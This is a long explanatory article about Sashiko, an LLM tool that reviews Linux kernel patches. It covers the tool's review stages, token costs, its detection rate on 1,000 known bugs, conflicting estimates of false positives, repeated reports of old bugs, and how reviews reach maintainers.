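Version 0.1.6 had nine stages. The guide describes the first seven and the last in the same words as the corresponding stages of version 0.2.5. The eighth stage merged the concerns, tried to prove or disprove them logically and rated their severity. By version 0.2.1, the developers had split this stage into separate stages for merging and verification, and added the comparison with dismissed concerns.

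The likely reason is the one Gushchin gave for splitting up the search for bugs: a model does worse when it has several jobs at once. In the old version, the model had to decide in one stage whether four complaints about the ring patch were the same, whether the complaint was true and how much it mattered. Merging first also avoids verifying the same bug four times. The comparison with dismissed concerns reuses work from the earlier stages, since a verifier needs to consider the reasons for ruling out a problem.

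It is unknown how much the new stages help. The guides for both versions give the same detection rate, 53.6%, and the same rough estimate of false positives, so neither figure can show an improvement.

### Bugs found, tokens spent and false alarms

Sashiko's developers want it to find more bugs, use fewer tokens and raise fewer false alarms. With a given model, improving one of these usually makes another worse. Gushchin described parts of this trade-off in several messages.

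The prompts affect the balance between missed bugs and false alarms. Gushchin, who had no firm figures, thought Mason's prompts had at first put so much weight on avoiding false positives that they missed real bugs, and said Mason was also looking to relax them. With the ring patch, for example, a model told to report only what it can prove may leave out the lock if it can't find every caller, since one of them might release it. If told to report anything suspicious, it will report the lock, and perhaps the enormous rings and the debugging message as well.

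Using more tokens can improve the balance to some extent. According to Gushchin, running the same review several times and combining the results gives a meaningful improvement. In a made-up example, a patch has two bugs. Each run has a 50% chance of finding each bug and raises one false alarm, which is different every time.

| Method | Real bugs reported, on average | False alarms | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
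| One run | 1 | 1 | 1× |
| Two runs, reporting everything | 1.5 | 2 | 2× |
| Two runs, reporting only what both found | 0.5 | 0 | 2× |

Reporting everything found in two runs catches 50% more bugs than a single run but doubles the false alarms. Reporting only what both runs found removes the false alarms, but also half of the real bugs a single run would have reported. A better method is to collect everything and then verify each item, as Sashiko does with the results of its seven stages. This uses even more tokens, and its success depends on how well the model can tell real bugs from false alarms.

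Gushchin reported in May that Sashiko averaged 3.5 million tokens per patch with Gemini 3.1 Pro, about twice as many as the early review that Conffab reproduced. At the Gemini 3 Pro prices of November 2025, that many tokens would cost an outside customer roughly $7 to $14 before discounts. The networking list gets about 150 patches per working day, which would take about 525 million tokens a day at this average. Token use varies widely between patches, depending on how deep into the code the model has to go.

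Mauro Carvalho Chehab, another kernel developer, wanted to run reviews with an open model on a personal graphics card and get an answer within a couple of minutes. Gushchin had tried something similar on a laptop, using a compressed model of lower quality, and got at most a few hundred tokens per second. At 300 tokens per second, an average review would take more than three hours. Gushchin said that Sashiko takes longer than a couple of minutes even on production hardware. Chehab expected any decent model to find most of the major problems, but Gushchin disagreed, because models differ in the types of bugs they find and in their false positives.

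Good subsystem prompts and provider discounts on repeated input can lower the cost of reviews without making them worse. For Claude, the discount applies to text resent within five minutes, according to the version 0.1.6 guide. A good subsystem prompt can save the model a long search, but a long prompt adds its own cost, and Gushchin warned that lengthy documentation might even be counterproductive.

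Another option is to use the severity ratings to limit what maintainers receive. Soon after the launch, Gushchin considered emailing only reviews with critical or high-severity bugs, or sending every review to the author but copying the maintainers only when there were serious concerns. This would spare maintainers the minor complaints without making the model search less thoroughly, but it depends on accurate ratings. If the model rated the ring patch's hang as "low", a maintainer who received only the serious findings would not see it.

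The right balance also depends on who is using the tool. For the public service, which reviews thousands of patches unattended, Gushchin cared most about stability and efficient use of tokens. A developer checking one unfinished patch might prefer to discuss it with the model as it works, and can tolerate more false alarms because follow-up questions are easy to ask and nobody else has to read the answers. A false alarm on a mailing list can take up the time of the author, the maintainer and anyone else who follows the thread. Gushchin and Brewer argue that the kernel needs a way to build trust in proposed changes. Too many false alarms would make this harder, since developers would soon stop reading the tool's emails.

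## How many bugs does Sashiko find, and how often is it wrong?

In its developers' main test, Sashiko found just over half of a large set of bugs that human reviewers had missed. The share of its findings that are wrong is much less certain. Estimates range from about 10% to about 50%, partly because people have counted different things.

### The test on 1,000 known bugs

For the Fixes: tag test, the Sashiko team used the latest 1,000 changes in the mainline kernel that had the tag. According to Gushchin's announcement, Sashiko with Gemini 3.1 Pro found 53% of the bugs that these changes fixed. The figure in the Linux Foundation's guide is 53.6%. The two figures differ by about six bugs and are effectively the same, because chance alone could move the result by three percentage points either way in a sample of 1,000.

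Chance can't explain the rise from the low 30s in the months before the launch, but some of the improvement might not carry over to other bugs. When developers repeatedly revise their prompts and keep whichever version scores best on one set of bugs, they partly fit the prompts to that set. Gushchin didn't say whether the team held some bugs back for a final check. The effect is probably modest, because it's hard to fit general instructions to 1,000 bugs from all over the kernel.

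The team also left the set unfiltered, so it includes bugs that code review can hardly catch, such as tricky build failures. If 150 of the 1,000 bugs were of this kind, Sashiko would have found 536 of the remaining 850, or 63%.

In another way, the set may be too easy. A race between two processors that happens once in a million boots may never get a Fixes: tag, so the set would leave it out. Developers may also have found some of the bugs using LLMs, and another LLM would have a better than average chance of finding those.

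### What counted as a match?

Deciding whether a review found a bug takes some judgement. For the driver patch that doesn't release a block of memory when start-up fails, a review that names the block and the failing step has clearly found the bug. A review with the question "does this function handle every error?" points to the right place but doesn't identify the leak. A third might report a leak of a different block in the same function. A strict judge would count only the first review as a success, while a lenient one might count all three.

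Gushchin doesn't explain in the announcement where the team drew this line, or whether a person or an LLM compared each review with the later fix. An LLM probably did at least some of the comparisons, since there were 1,000 reviews and the team kept repeating the test. *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (2026), a study of LLMs that repair kernel bugs, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge some of its results and warned that the model's verdicts might differ from an expert's.

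### Could the model have seen the fixes?

A model would have an unfair advantage if the later fix was in its training data or if it looked the fix up during the review.

The possibility that the model saw the fixes in training is probably the smaller worry. Even if only one in ten changes accepted into Linux had a Fixes: tag, 1,000 tagged changes would accumulate in about six weeks, so the fixes in the test were probably only weeks or months old. Companies usually stop collecting training data well before they release a model, so Gemini 3.1 Pro is unlikely to have seen many of these fixes.

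A more serious possibility is that the model looked up the fixes, because it can search the kernel's git history. In an up-to-date repository, a single search for the faulty change's identifier would find the fix. A tester can prevent this by giving the model a copy of the history that ends at the change under review, but Gushchin didn't say in the announcement whether the team did so. If the model had routinely looked up the fixes, though, it should have scored far more than 53%.

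*Beyond Crash-to-Patch* took more visible precautions. It used bugs that developers had fixed after the models' training data ended, told the agent not to consult later commits or the mailing list archives, and checked the agent's reasoning to see whether it had obeyed. These and other requirements, such as a working way to trigger each bug, left only six bugs. The Sashiko team's set is far larger, but outsiders know less about how the team controlled the test.

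Outsiders can run their own tests because the package for Sashiko 0.2.1 includes a folder of benchmarks. The developer asb tried the smallest set with Kimi K2.5, a model anyone can download, and called the early signs promising, although the model had trouble producing output in the required format. asb gave no detection rate in that discussion.

### Did Sashiko do better than human reviewers?

Gushchin defended the 53% by pointing out that human reviewers had missed all of these bugs. The guide describes Sashiko as "in some sense" already above human level.

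The 100% figure follows from how the team chose the bugs, since a set made from Fixes: tags contains only bugs that human reviewers missed. On a set of 1,000 bugs that people had caught on the mailing lists, human reviewers would score 100%, and Sashiko would almost certainly score less.

Suppose developers post patches with 100 bugs. Human reviewers catch 70, and Sashiko finds 16 of the 30 they miss, or 53%. This doesn't show how many of the other 70 Sashiko would have found. Its total would be 44 bugs if it found 40% of them and 79 if it found 90%, so the same 53% is possible whether Sashiko finds far fewer bugs than human reviewers or more.

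The test is better evidence for Sashiko as an additional reviewer, which is how kernel developers use it. In this example, adding Sashiko to human review would reduce the number of bugs that reach the kernel from 30 to 14 out of 100. That assumes patch authors act on every correct finding, which they're less likely to do if many findings are wrong.

### Why a high catch rate can hide many false alarms

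The test results don't include what else Sashiko reported about the 1,000 changes. Suppose maintainers receive 1,000 patches, 100 with a bug and 900 clean, and Sashiko finds 53 of the 100 bugs. The table shows how the share of false alarms depends on the number of clean patches Sashiko wrongly flags, counting one alarm per patch.

| Clean patches wrongly flagged | False alarms | Bugs found | Alarms that are correct |
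|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 53 | 85% |
| 5% | 45 | 53 | 54% |
| 20% | 180 | 53 | 23% |

The catch rate is 53% in every row. In the first row, a developer would have good reason to take each alarm seriously. In the last row, more than three quarters of the alarms are wrong, and most people would soon stop reading them.

The share of patches that have bugs also affects how often Sashiko's alarms are correct. If 200 of the 1,000 patches had bugs and Sashiko wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones, 73% of its alarms would be correct instead of 54%. The same tool can therefore seem more accurate to a maintainer whose contributors make more mistakes.

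Statisticians normally use "false positive rate" for the share of clean patches that a test wrongly flags, as in the table's first column, but kernel developers mostly seem to mean the share of findings that are wrong. In March, Gushchin asked sceptics to imagine a system that finds every bug but has a false positive rate of 20%, and thought many people would find it attractive. In the invented set with 100 buggy patches, such a system would raise 180 false alarms if it wrongly flagged 20% of the clean patches, but only 25 if 20% of its findings were wrong. Gushchin probably meant the second.

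Besides wasting time, false alarms may lead authors to add new bugs when they change correct code to satisfy a reviewer, as iabervon (2026) pointed out in *False positive identification rate*, a comment on LWN. If this happened often enough, the new bugs could outnumber the ones Sashiko finds. In the table's middle row, authors would have to add more than one new bug per false alarm to cancel out the 53 bugs Sashiko catches, which seems very unlikely. In the last row, three new bugs for every ten false alarms would be enough.

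### What people found in real reviews

Several people have estimated how often Sashiko is right about patches on the mailing lists. Their figures look contradictory at first.

| Source | What they counted | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation guide | Probably single findings | Developers read a limited number of reviews | "Well within 20%" false |
| Gushchin, May 2026 | Probably single findings | Report on 1,500 threads | About 85% true and 10% false; nearly 97% accuracy for critical and high severity |
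| Morton, March 2026 | Whole reviews | Authors' replies to Morton's emails | Roughly 60% with at least one correct finding |
| Stoakes, March 2026 | Single findings | Personal experience in memory management | Roughly 50% valid |

The guide's figure is the least reliable because the developers judged their own tool on a small number of reviews. They also describe most of the false positives as a "gray zone", so another reader might have classified them differently.

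Gushchin's May report covers far more reviews and is the best evidence that most findings are true. But Gushchin has an interest in the result, and the figures depend on who judged the findings. Gushchin had planned to have Sashiko analyse developers' replies. If the verdicts came from those replies, they could be wrong in either direction, because a busy developer may accept a doubtful finding to get a patch merged or reject a real bug after a quick look.

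The accuracy figure for critical and high-severity findings is the most useful one for a maintainer with little time. At 97% accuracy, about one in 30 of these findings is wrong. But the figure doesn't measure how many serious bugs Sashiko missed or rated too low.

The "roughly 60%" comes from an argument about memory management patches. Andrew Morton had been emailing authors about Sashiko's reviews of their work, and went back through those emails. In 22 cases the author replied that the patch needed changes, in two the author replied that it didn't, and in one Morton couldn't tell. "A few more" authors said their patch was fine but other code needed changing, and 10 to 15 had not yet replied. Morton thought this was a very high hit rate.

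Lorenzo Stoakes, another memory management maintainer, used the same counts to argue the opposite. Stoakes assumed 10 unanswered emails and divided 22 by 35, which gives 63% and counts every unanswered email as a failure for Sashiko. Assuming 15 unanswered emails would give 55%, and excluding unanswered emails would give 22 out of 25, or 88%. All three calculations omit the few authors who said other code needed changing, although Sashiko had presumably found something real in those cases.

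Morton's sample may also be biased, because he chose which authors to email and may have skipped reviews that looked obviously wrong. The count relies on the authors' judgement, so if a Sashiko review led an author to change correct code, as iabervon feared, Morton would have counted it as a hit. A "needed" change could fix anything from a memory corruption bug to a misleading comment.

### One correct finding doesn't make a correct review

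Stoakes mainly objected that Morton had counted whole reviews. A review counts as a hit if at least one of its findings is correct, even if the author also had to investigate several wrong ones.

Suppose every review has two findings and 60% of reviews contain at least one correct finding. Let *p* be the chance that a single finding is correct, and assume that one finding being right or wrong has no effect on the other. The chance that both are wrong is then (1 − *p*)², and this must equal 40%:

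(1 − *p*)² = 0.4, so 1 − *p* ≈ 0.63 and *p* ≈ 0.37

About 37% of the findings are correct. In 100 reviews with two findings each, about 14 would have two correct findings, 46 would have one, and 40 would have none.

In practice, the accuracy of findings in the same review is probably correlated. If the model gets the purpose of a patch wrong, everything it reports about that patch may be wrong. If each review has two findings and 60% of reviews have at least one correct finding, then between 30% and 60% of all findings are correct. The share is 30% if no review has more than one correct finding, and 60% if both findings in a review are always right or wrong together.

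Two findings per review is a realistic assumption. In *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, Exelbierd (2026) extracted 466 findings from 204 reviews of memory management patches, or about 2.3 per review. He sorted them by subject but did not check whether they were correct. The gap between the share of reviews with a correct finding and the share of findings that are correct grows when reviews contain more findings. If each review had five independent findings and 60% of reviews contained at least one correct finding, only about 17% of findings would be correct.

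Stoakes estimated that about 50% of individual findings were valid. By the same calculation, 75% of two-finding reviews would contain at least one correct finding. That is well within the 55% to 88% range that Morton's counts allow, so the two maintainers' figures are compatible. They disagreed about what to do with a tool this accurate. Morton thought that even a 50% hit rate would justify the time people spend checking its output.

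If 10% of findings are false, as in Gushchin's report, about 19% of reviews with two findings contain at least one false finding. An author could reasonably feel that Sashiko is often wrong even at that rate.

### Why the estimates differ so much

One likely reason for the gap between Gushchin's 85% and Stoakes's 50% is that "noise" includes true findings that aren't worth anyone's time, as well as false claims. Gushchin gave the example of syzkaller, the kernel fuzzer, which usually has hundreds of open bugs that are all real but not always a high priority. Both figures seem to refer to single findings, so the gap can't be explained by one counting reviews and the other counting findings.

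Sashiko's success rate depends on whether you count all true findings or only useful ones. Suppose it reports 20 problems, of which ten are worth fixing, seven are true but trivial, two are false, and one can't be decided. Then 85% of the findings are known to be true and 10% false, but only 50% are useful.

This may be only part of the explanation. When discussing one of his own series in March, Stoakes described the output as about half "noise" and half "signal", but he also wrote that only about half of the individual reports "have validity", which sounds more like a complaint about false claims. In his first reaction to the launch, he had said that Sashiko got "quite a bit wrong" and seemed confused. He found it a lot noisier than Mason's prompts with Claude.

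Some of the difference may be due to timing, since Stoakes gave his estimates within about a week of the launch and Gushchin reported two months later. But Gushchin confirmed that the public service was still using Gemini 3.1 Pro in mid-May, so any improvement by then must have come from the prompts or the review procedure. In a later exchange with Ian Rogers, Stoakes still put the signal in memory management at about 50%, but he called the tool "a game changer" because it does the tedious work of following a chain of conditions through the code.

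Accuracy also seems to depend on the programming language. Danilo Krummrich, who had asked for Sashiko to cover the driver core mailing list, found its feedback very decent on C code but not quite as good yet on Rust. Gushchin suggested that the model may have had relatively little Rust kernel code to learn from. Most of the kernel is in C, so an average over all patches could hide a weakness in Rust.

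Maintainers of different subsystems came to opposite conclusions within a day in May. Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, complained of many false positives, misleading comments and "useless noise", which had changed his mind about how useful the tool was. Theodore Ts'o replied that the ext4 filesystem's developers had tried it and found its false-positive rate low enough. Neither gave numbers, and both could be right about the patches they see.

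### How many false positives are too many?

The makers of static analysers faced this question long before LLMs. When mirabilos (2026), in *Everyone insane or what?*, mocked the idea that 20% is acceptable, LWN readers replied by bringing up Coverity, an analyser that has checked kernel code for years. Its developers aimed to keep false positives below 20% and found that rates above 30% caused trouble. By this standard, Gushchin's 10% would be good and Stoakes's 50% would be far too high.

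A wrong finding from an LLM may, however, take more effort to dismiss than a wrong warning from an analyser. Coverity's warnings come from fixed rules, so a developer who has recognised one bad warning can quickly dismiss the next one like it. Sashiko can give a new and plausible argument for each wrong finding. Stoakes complained that some findings were so complicated that only an expert could tell whether they mattered.

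Even a mistaken report can be useful, however. Paolo Bonzini, who maintains the kernel's KVM virtualisation code, wrote on LWN that most developers he had discussed it with found the false-positive rate acceptable. He compared handling the reports to answering a maintainer's review, which also has false positives, except that "we just call them questions instead". Sashiko had found six things worth changing in one of his own patch series. Some were small bugs, and others were places where a better comment would also help human readers. The comparison with a maintainer is imperfect, because a maintainer learns from the answer to a needless question, but the answer doesn't affect Sashiko's later reviews unless someone changes its prompts.

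### An error about a hardware specification

Damien Le Moal, who maintains the kernel's ATA disk code, described a case in which Sashiko got a hardware specification wrong. Reviews of drivers are especially prone to this kind of error, because the rules a device follows are often in a document outside the kernel source.

For example, the patch that rejects oversized receive rings allows a ring of exactly `max_count` blocks. Some cards need to keep one block empty to distinguish a full ring from an empty one, and for those cards the limit would be one too high. Only the card's manual can show whether the limit is right, because the C code looks equally sensible either way. If the manual isn't in the kernel repository, the model has to rely on what it learned in training, which may describe a similar card or an older version of the standard.

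Sashiko's later stages offer little protection here, because checking a concern against the source code can't reveal that the model's recall of a manual is wrong. A maintainer who knows the hardware may see the mistake at once, but a new contributor may not have the manual and might change a correct driver to match the review.

### Better ways to measure mistakes

At the launch, Gushchin wrote that the project "desperately" needed better benchmarks for false positives and asked for a vetted set of perfect commits, in which any bug Sashiko reported would be a false positive. Stoakes doubted that the kernel contains any perfect commits, "certainly not mine", and Gushchin agreed that this was why the problem is so hard. A commit without a Fixes: tag pointing to it may still have a bug that nobody has found. If Sashiko reported that bug, the test would wrongly count the report as a false positive.

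Another approach is to have experts check a random sample of findings. This wouldn't need any perfect commits, and 200 findings would be enough to estimate an accuracy of about 85% to within five percentage points. Two maintainers could judge each finding independently and label false claims differently from trivial ones, which would also show how much of the present disagreement is about taste. But it would take many hours from experts who are already short of time.

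A program can do some of this checking. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026) describes ReproCue, which takes a patch and its AI review, writes a small program meant to trigger the reported crash, and runs it. If the kernel crashes as described in the review, the patch author has direct evidence of the bug and doesn't have to rely on the review's reasoning. A failed attempt is only weak evidence against the bug, since the crash may need rare timing or a device that the test machine lacks. ReproCue also can't confirm findings that don't involve a crash, such as a misleading commit message or a limit that contradicts a card's manual.

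## Why do authors get reports of old bugs, and new findings on each revision?

Authors get reports of old bugs because Sashiko reads the code around a patch as well as the patch itself. They get new findings on each revision because each review is a new, partly random search that misses some of the problems it could have found.

The patch that rejects oversized receive rings can show how an old bug gets into a review. Suppose the driver's resize function has had another flaw for years. It stops the receiver, tries to allocate a new ring, and if that fails, returns without restarting the receiver. The patch doesn't touch those lines, but the model reads the whole function to check the new code and may report this pre-existing bug. The report would be correct and useful, but an author who wanted to add one simple check would now have a second problem to think about.

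### What 204 reviews contained

In *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, Brian Exelbierd, who works on Linux at Microsoft, measured how often this happens. On 1 April 2026 he downloaded Sashiko's data on all 406 patch sets from the memory management list and on a sample of 500 from LKML. Sashiko's reviews of 252 of the memory management patch sets had findings. Exelbierd had the full text of 204 of these reviews, which contained 466 findings.

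He sorted the findings with a program that searches for about 50 text patterns. Phrases such as "this patch adds" suggest that a finding is patch-specific, mentions of callers or locks suggest that it is about the patch's interaction with existing code, and "not introduced by this patch" suggests that it is pre-existing. If a finding fitted several categories, the program chose pre-existing over interaction, and interaction over patch-specific. An LLM wrote the program, but the program doesn't use one, so it always gives the same result for the same text.

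| What the finding is about | Share of findings | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| The submitted patch | 72% | 74 words |
| Interaction with existing code | 12% | 103 words |
| A pre-existing bug | 9% | 62 words |
| Unclassified | 8% | 47 words |

The missing unlock in the ring patch would belong in the second row, since the new `return` is harmful only because older code has taken a lock. Findings like this take longer to explain. Exelbierd thought they were arguably the hardest for a human reviewer to produce, and so the most valuable.

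Comments on old bugs add only about 12 words to the average review, but 81% of the reviews had none. In the other 19%, they took up 28% of the text on average, or about 19 lines, and in a few reviews more than three quarters. Most of the affected reviews must have had just one such comment, because there were about 42 comments (9% of 466 findings) in about 39 reviews (19% of 204). This suggests that LWN was mistaken in saying that the affected reviews often have several.

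Exelbierd estimated that when a review has findings, the patch author has roughly a one-in-five chance of hearing about someone else's bug. If the 48 reviews he couldn't analyse were similar to the rest, about 12% of all 406 patch sets got a report of an old bug.

The study leaves open whether the findings are right, and it probably undercounts old bugs. LWN reader pm215 pointed out that the program recognises an old bug only if the review describes it as old, and gave the example of a review that covered only existing problems without identifying them as old. Exelbierd agreed that his method would miss it, and said he had avoided using an LLM to classify findings because he would have had to verify its work. The undercount could be large. If one in ten of the findings classed as patch-specific were about old code, the share of pre-existing bugs would rise from 9% to about 16%.

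Someone still has to fix these bugs. Paul McKenney, a long-standing kernel developer, commented on LWN that it doesn't have to be the person who sent the patch, especially if that person is a newcomer. But a newcomer may not know this and may assume that the patch can't be merged until every point in the review is settled.

### Do the same old bugs keep coming back?

Exelbierd also tested whether Sashiko reports the same old bug each time someone sends a patch to nearby code. His program compared the wording of reviews within each of 16 subsystems on LKML that had at least five reviewed patches. Only one pair of findings was similar enough to count as a duplicate, and both were about similar patches from the same author. He concluded that repetition wasn't what annoyed maintainers, and thought a larger sample was unlikely to change this.

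In May 2026, however, developers complained that the same old issues kept returning. Both could be true, for several reasons.

Sashiko can repeat a finding only if it reviews the same code twice. Five patches to a subsystem make ten pairs, but the patches in most pairs probably change different files. Exelbierd also collected his data only 15 days after the public announcement, when few authors would have gone through many revisions. By mid-May, the service had reviewed over six more weeks of patches, including many new versions of earlier ones.

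An LLM can also describe one bug in many ways, such as "the receiver stays stopped if allocation fails" and "missing restart on the error path". A person would recognize these as the same complaint, but a text comparison might not match them.

Repeated reports can also be rare across the kernel but very annoying for a few people. An author who posts seven versions of a patch next to an obvious old bug may get seven reports of it. A maintainer who reads every patch to one badly written driver would see similar repetition. Exelbierd's result is good evidence that duplicates made up little of Sashiko's early output, but much weaker evidence of what happens to one series over several months.

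### Why a new version brings new findings

Chuck Lever, who maintains the kernel's NFS file server, sent one series of 18 patches seven or eight times as new problems appeared. The average networking series goes through 2.24 versions. Some new findings are to be expected, because each version has new code and a fix can introduce its own bug. But Sashiko can also report a problem in version 6 in code that hasn't changed since version 1.

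The Linux Foundation's guide warns that with the same input, Sashiko "might find or not find bugs (or find other bugs)". Gushchin said in May that the results differ every time, even with the same model, program and prompts. The earlier networking reviewer had the same randomness.

This can prolong a patch series. Suppose 18 patches have 20 problems that Sashiko can find, and each review has a 50% chance of finding each one. The author fixes everything Sashiko reports and never adds a new bug.

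| Version | New problems reported, on average | Chance that at least one problem is still unreported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Nearly 100% |
| 2 | 5 | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 93% |
| 4 | 1.3 | 72% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 47% |
| 6 | 0.3 | 27% |
| 7 | 0.2 | 15% |

So even a perfectly careful author might need six or seven versions. Problems also vary in how hard they are to find. One that Sashiko has only a 10% chance of finding in each review has about an even chance of still being unreported after seven reviews. An obvious old bug with a 90% chance would be reported in about six of the seven if nobody fixed it. Authors can therefore see the same old bugs reported repeatedly while new findings keep appearing.

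False alarms make it even harder to get a clean review, because fixing bugs doesn't prevent them. If Sashiko had a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about each patch, and these chances were independent, a flawless series of 18 patches would get at least one 85% of the time.

Defenders of the tool replied that human reviewers do the same. This is fair, since a maintainer may well notice a locking bug in version 4 after spending versions 1 to 3 arguing about the design. But a human reviewer usually remembers the earlier discussion, and eventually is satisfied and gives a "Reviewed-by:" line. Sashiko's reviews have no such end point, so someone has to decide when to stop revising. Miquèl, who maintains flash-memory code, wrote in August that most of Sashiko's findings were correct "but not always worth another version".

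A different model can also change the result. In June, Nicolai Buchwitz sent a patch for a Broadcom network driver. The public service found nothing wrong with it, but the networking developers' copy of Sashiko reported problems that Simon Horman, who forwarded the review, considered valid or at least plausible. Buchwitz asked what the difference was, hoping to improve the checks he ran before posting. Jacob Keller found from the logs that the public service had used Gemini 3.1 Pro and the networking copy had used Claude Opus 4.7, with slightly different system prompts. He added that chance could also play a part. A single comparison can't separate these three causes; that would require running each model several times on the same patch with the same prompts.

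### Long series and misleading commit messages

Developers have reported weaker results on large series. Lever's 18 patches were already slightly more than the 15 or so that the kernel's guide recommends sending at once. Long series are probably harder to review because the model has to keep track of code that changes from one patch to the next, and two patches that are each correct alone may cause a bug together. A function in patch 3 might assume that a pointer is never NULL, and patch 14 might add a caller that passes NULL. To find this bug, the model has to retain or look up the assumption in patch 3.

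A single long patch may be less of a problem. Slides from Red Hat for a networking conference describe the typical new driver as a patch of several thousand to tens of thousands of lines, written without reviewers in mind. Human reviewers used to check the basic locking and the use of common kernel functions, but they didn't read every line, so obvious bugs could get in. According to the slides, Sashiko does review line by line and "does not surrender after 10KLoC" (10,000 lines of code). That doesn't mean it is as accurate on line 9,000 as on line 90, but even a weak review of those lines is an improvement if no human would have read them.

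The model can also rely too heavily on what the patch's author says. In one case, Sashiko treated a misleading commit message as true. Sashiko is meant to compare the message with the code, but some statements are hard to check. For example, if the message for the ring patch said "the caller releases the lock if this function fails", the model might fail to find the caller, accept the statement, and dismiss the missing unlock as intended behaviour.

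Unlike the random misses in the table, this kind of mistake comes from a false statement that every review of the patch starts with, so running Sashiko again may not help much. A different model might be less likely to accept the statement, or a tester could run one of the reviews without the commit message and see whether the findings change. However, that review would lack useful context, since the message often explains why a strange-looking line is correct.

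### Which remedies exist?

One proposed remedy is to run several reviews of each version and combine the findings. In the made-up series above, two reviews per version would find 75% of the remaining problems each time instead of 50%. The author would get as far by version 3 as by version 6 with single reviews. Both approaches take six reviews, but running two per version would leave the author and maintainers with three fewer versions to deal with. The extra review would be less worthwhile for a small patch that needs only one version.

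Long series are expensive to review. At Gushchin's average of 3.5 million tokens per patch, one review of 18 patches uses 63 million tokens, and reviewing seven or eight versions uses between 440 and 500 million. At the November 2025 Gemini prices, those seven or eight reviews would cost an outside customer roughly $900 to $2,000 before discounts.

The networking developers now have a version of this remedy: the multi-model reviews that Kicinski announced in August, in the message davidgerard quoted. Using several models should help more than running one model repeatedly. Gushchin had said in April that "in a perfect world" Sashiko would run reviews with all the best models. Some companies also use several tools before they post patches. Mark Bloch, who works on the mlx5 network driver, wrote in April that three internal AI tools, one of them Sashiko, were reviewing each commit. This moves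 some of the revisions off the mailing list, but developers then have three reviews to read.

Another proposal is for Sashiko to compare each revision with the previous one. It could then mark which findings are new, which are repeats, and which concern code that hasn't changed since the last review. An author would at least know whether a late finding was due to the latest edit. The Linux Foundation's guide for version 0.2.5 doesn't list this among the program's features or stages. Sashiko does compare its findings with concerns it has dismissed, but only within the same review. A possible drawback of the proposal is that a model given its old findings might concentrate on them and search less widely for others.

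Developers also suggested leaving "ToDo" comments in the code next to known problems. This is possible today, since the model reads the surrounding code and would see a comment such as "ToDo: restart the receiver if allocation fails". The comment would also help people reading the code. But someone has to send a patch to add it, the model may report the problem anyway, and an outdated comment could mislead the model, as a bad commit message can.

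In April, Gushchin described a more ambitious plan for old bugs. Sashiko would leave them out of reviews of new patches and put them in a database, remove duplicates, and sort them by source file and subsystem. Maintainers would see a limited list for the files they look after. However, Gushchin worried that many bugs would stay in the database forever, whereas reporting them with new patches gave them a better chance of being fixed. He suggested letting each subsystem choose.

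Pratyush Yadav, another kernel developer, shared the worry. He said that while reviewing a series, he has the code fresh in mind and can quickly write a small fix, but he would be less likely to search a database later. He proposed showing old bugs separately within the review, perhaps with a way to hide them. He added that his subsystems get far fewer patches than networking, so the noise bothers him less.

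This seems a better default than a database alone, but a simple split into old and new wouldn't suit every bug, because a patch can make an old bug much worse. For example, if a patch lets every user resize the ring, which only administrators could do before, the old failure to restart the receiver gives any user an easy way to disconnect the machine. The author should hear about that bug even though the patch didn't change the faulty lines.

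Neither the database nor the separate display seems to have reached maintainers by late summer. On 25 August, Miquèl complained that Sashiko still flagged pre-existing issues at the same level as new ones. The guide for version 0.2.5 doesn't mention a database of old bugs either.

Miquèl also wanted a way to tell Sashiko that a finding was a hallucination and that it should stop repeating it. pm215 had suggested something like this in April, based on Coverity's web interface, where developers can mark a report as correct, a false positive or a pre-existing bug. Such labels would help with the repeated findings and provide the accuracy data that the project lacks.

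The surest way to stop reports of an old bug is to fix it. In April, Kicinski wondered how many of these bugs were simple enough for an LLM to patch, since it already has the context from the review. Gushchin guessed fewer than half but admitted this might be "wildly off", and newer models can probably fix more. Someone would still have to review each patch, and some would go to maintainers who already have more patches than they can read.

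## How do the reviews reach developers, and which parts of the kernel use them?

Anyone can read Sashiko's reviews on the public service's website. The service also emails reviews for subsystems whose maintainers request it. Developers can fetch the reviews with their usual mailing-list tools, or run Sashiko themselves before they post a patch. Each subsystem decides how to use the reviews, so an author may get a reply from Sashiko on one list but not on another.

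### The website, b4 and hkml

At launch, developers could read reviews only on the website. This suited those who wanted AI reviews without setting up an AI tool. One developer who replied to Gushchin's announcement felt uncomfortable running such tools and called Sashiko the first free web service of its kind they knew of. But patch authors who had never heard of the website wouldn't see their reviews, and maintainers had to keep checking it for new ones.

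Two existing tools reduce this work. Many maintainers use b4, by Konstantin Ryabitsev, to download patches from the kernel's mail archive and apply them. Its newer "b4 review" command displays patches in a terminal, where a reviewer can run checkpatch with one keypress, write comments, or send the patch to an LLM reviewer. Ryabitsev was still connecting it to Sashiko when Corbet tried an early version in March, but six days later an LWN reader reported that users could turn on the connection. SeongJae Park was adding similar support to hkml, a program for reading the kernel's mailing lists.

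These tools show reviews only to people who ask for them. The drawback is that two people discussing a patch may not know that only one of them has read Sashiko's comments.

### Email, and who receives it

By May the public service was also emailing reviews. The email settings are in a file in the project's public repository and apply to whole mailing lists. To join, or to limit the emails, a maintainer can ask the Sashiko team to change the list's settings or submit a patch that does so. Krzysztof Kozlowski, who maintains the kernel's devicetree files (descriptions of hardware), said in May that he had sent a patch to stop the emails.

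The project has a guide for maintainers. In June Miquèl put three questions about email to the flash-memory developers, along with a link to it:

- Should Sashiko reply to everyone on the thread, only to the author, or to a list of named people?
- Should there be an embargo, presumably a delay before the email goes out?
- Should Sashiko send a message when it finds nothing wrong?

Miquèl favoured sending the reviews to everyone without an embargo, including a message when Sashiko found no problems in a patch. Michael Walle, another maintainer of that code, wanted the reviews to go only to the maintainers, who would check them and forward the useful ones, because he feared that authors would otherwise respond to useless or wrong suggestions. Takahiro Kuwano of Infineon also leaned towards this option. It protects newcomers best, but it gives the maintainers more messages to read, and an author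 may wait days for a comment that Sashiko wrote within hours.

Sending a review only to the author causes a different problem. If Sashiko emails the author of the ring patch privately about the missing unlock, and the author reorganises the function's locking in version 2, the maintainers see a larger change without knowing the reason. In May, Danilo Krummrich, who maintains the driver core, asked for these private emails to include an instruction to raise the points on the list before acting on them, and he offered to add it himself.

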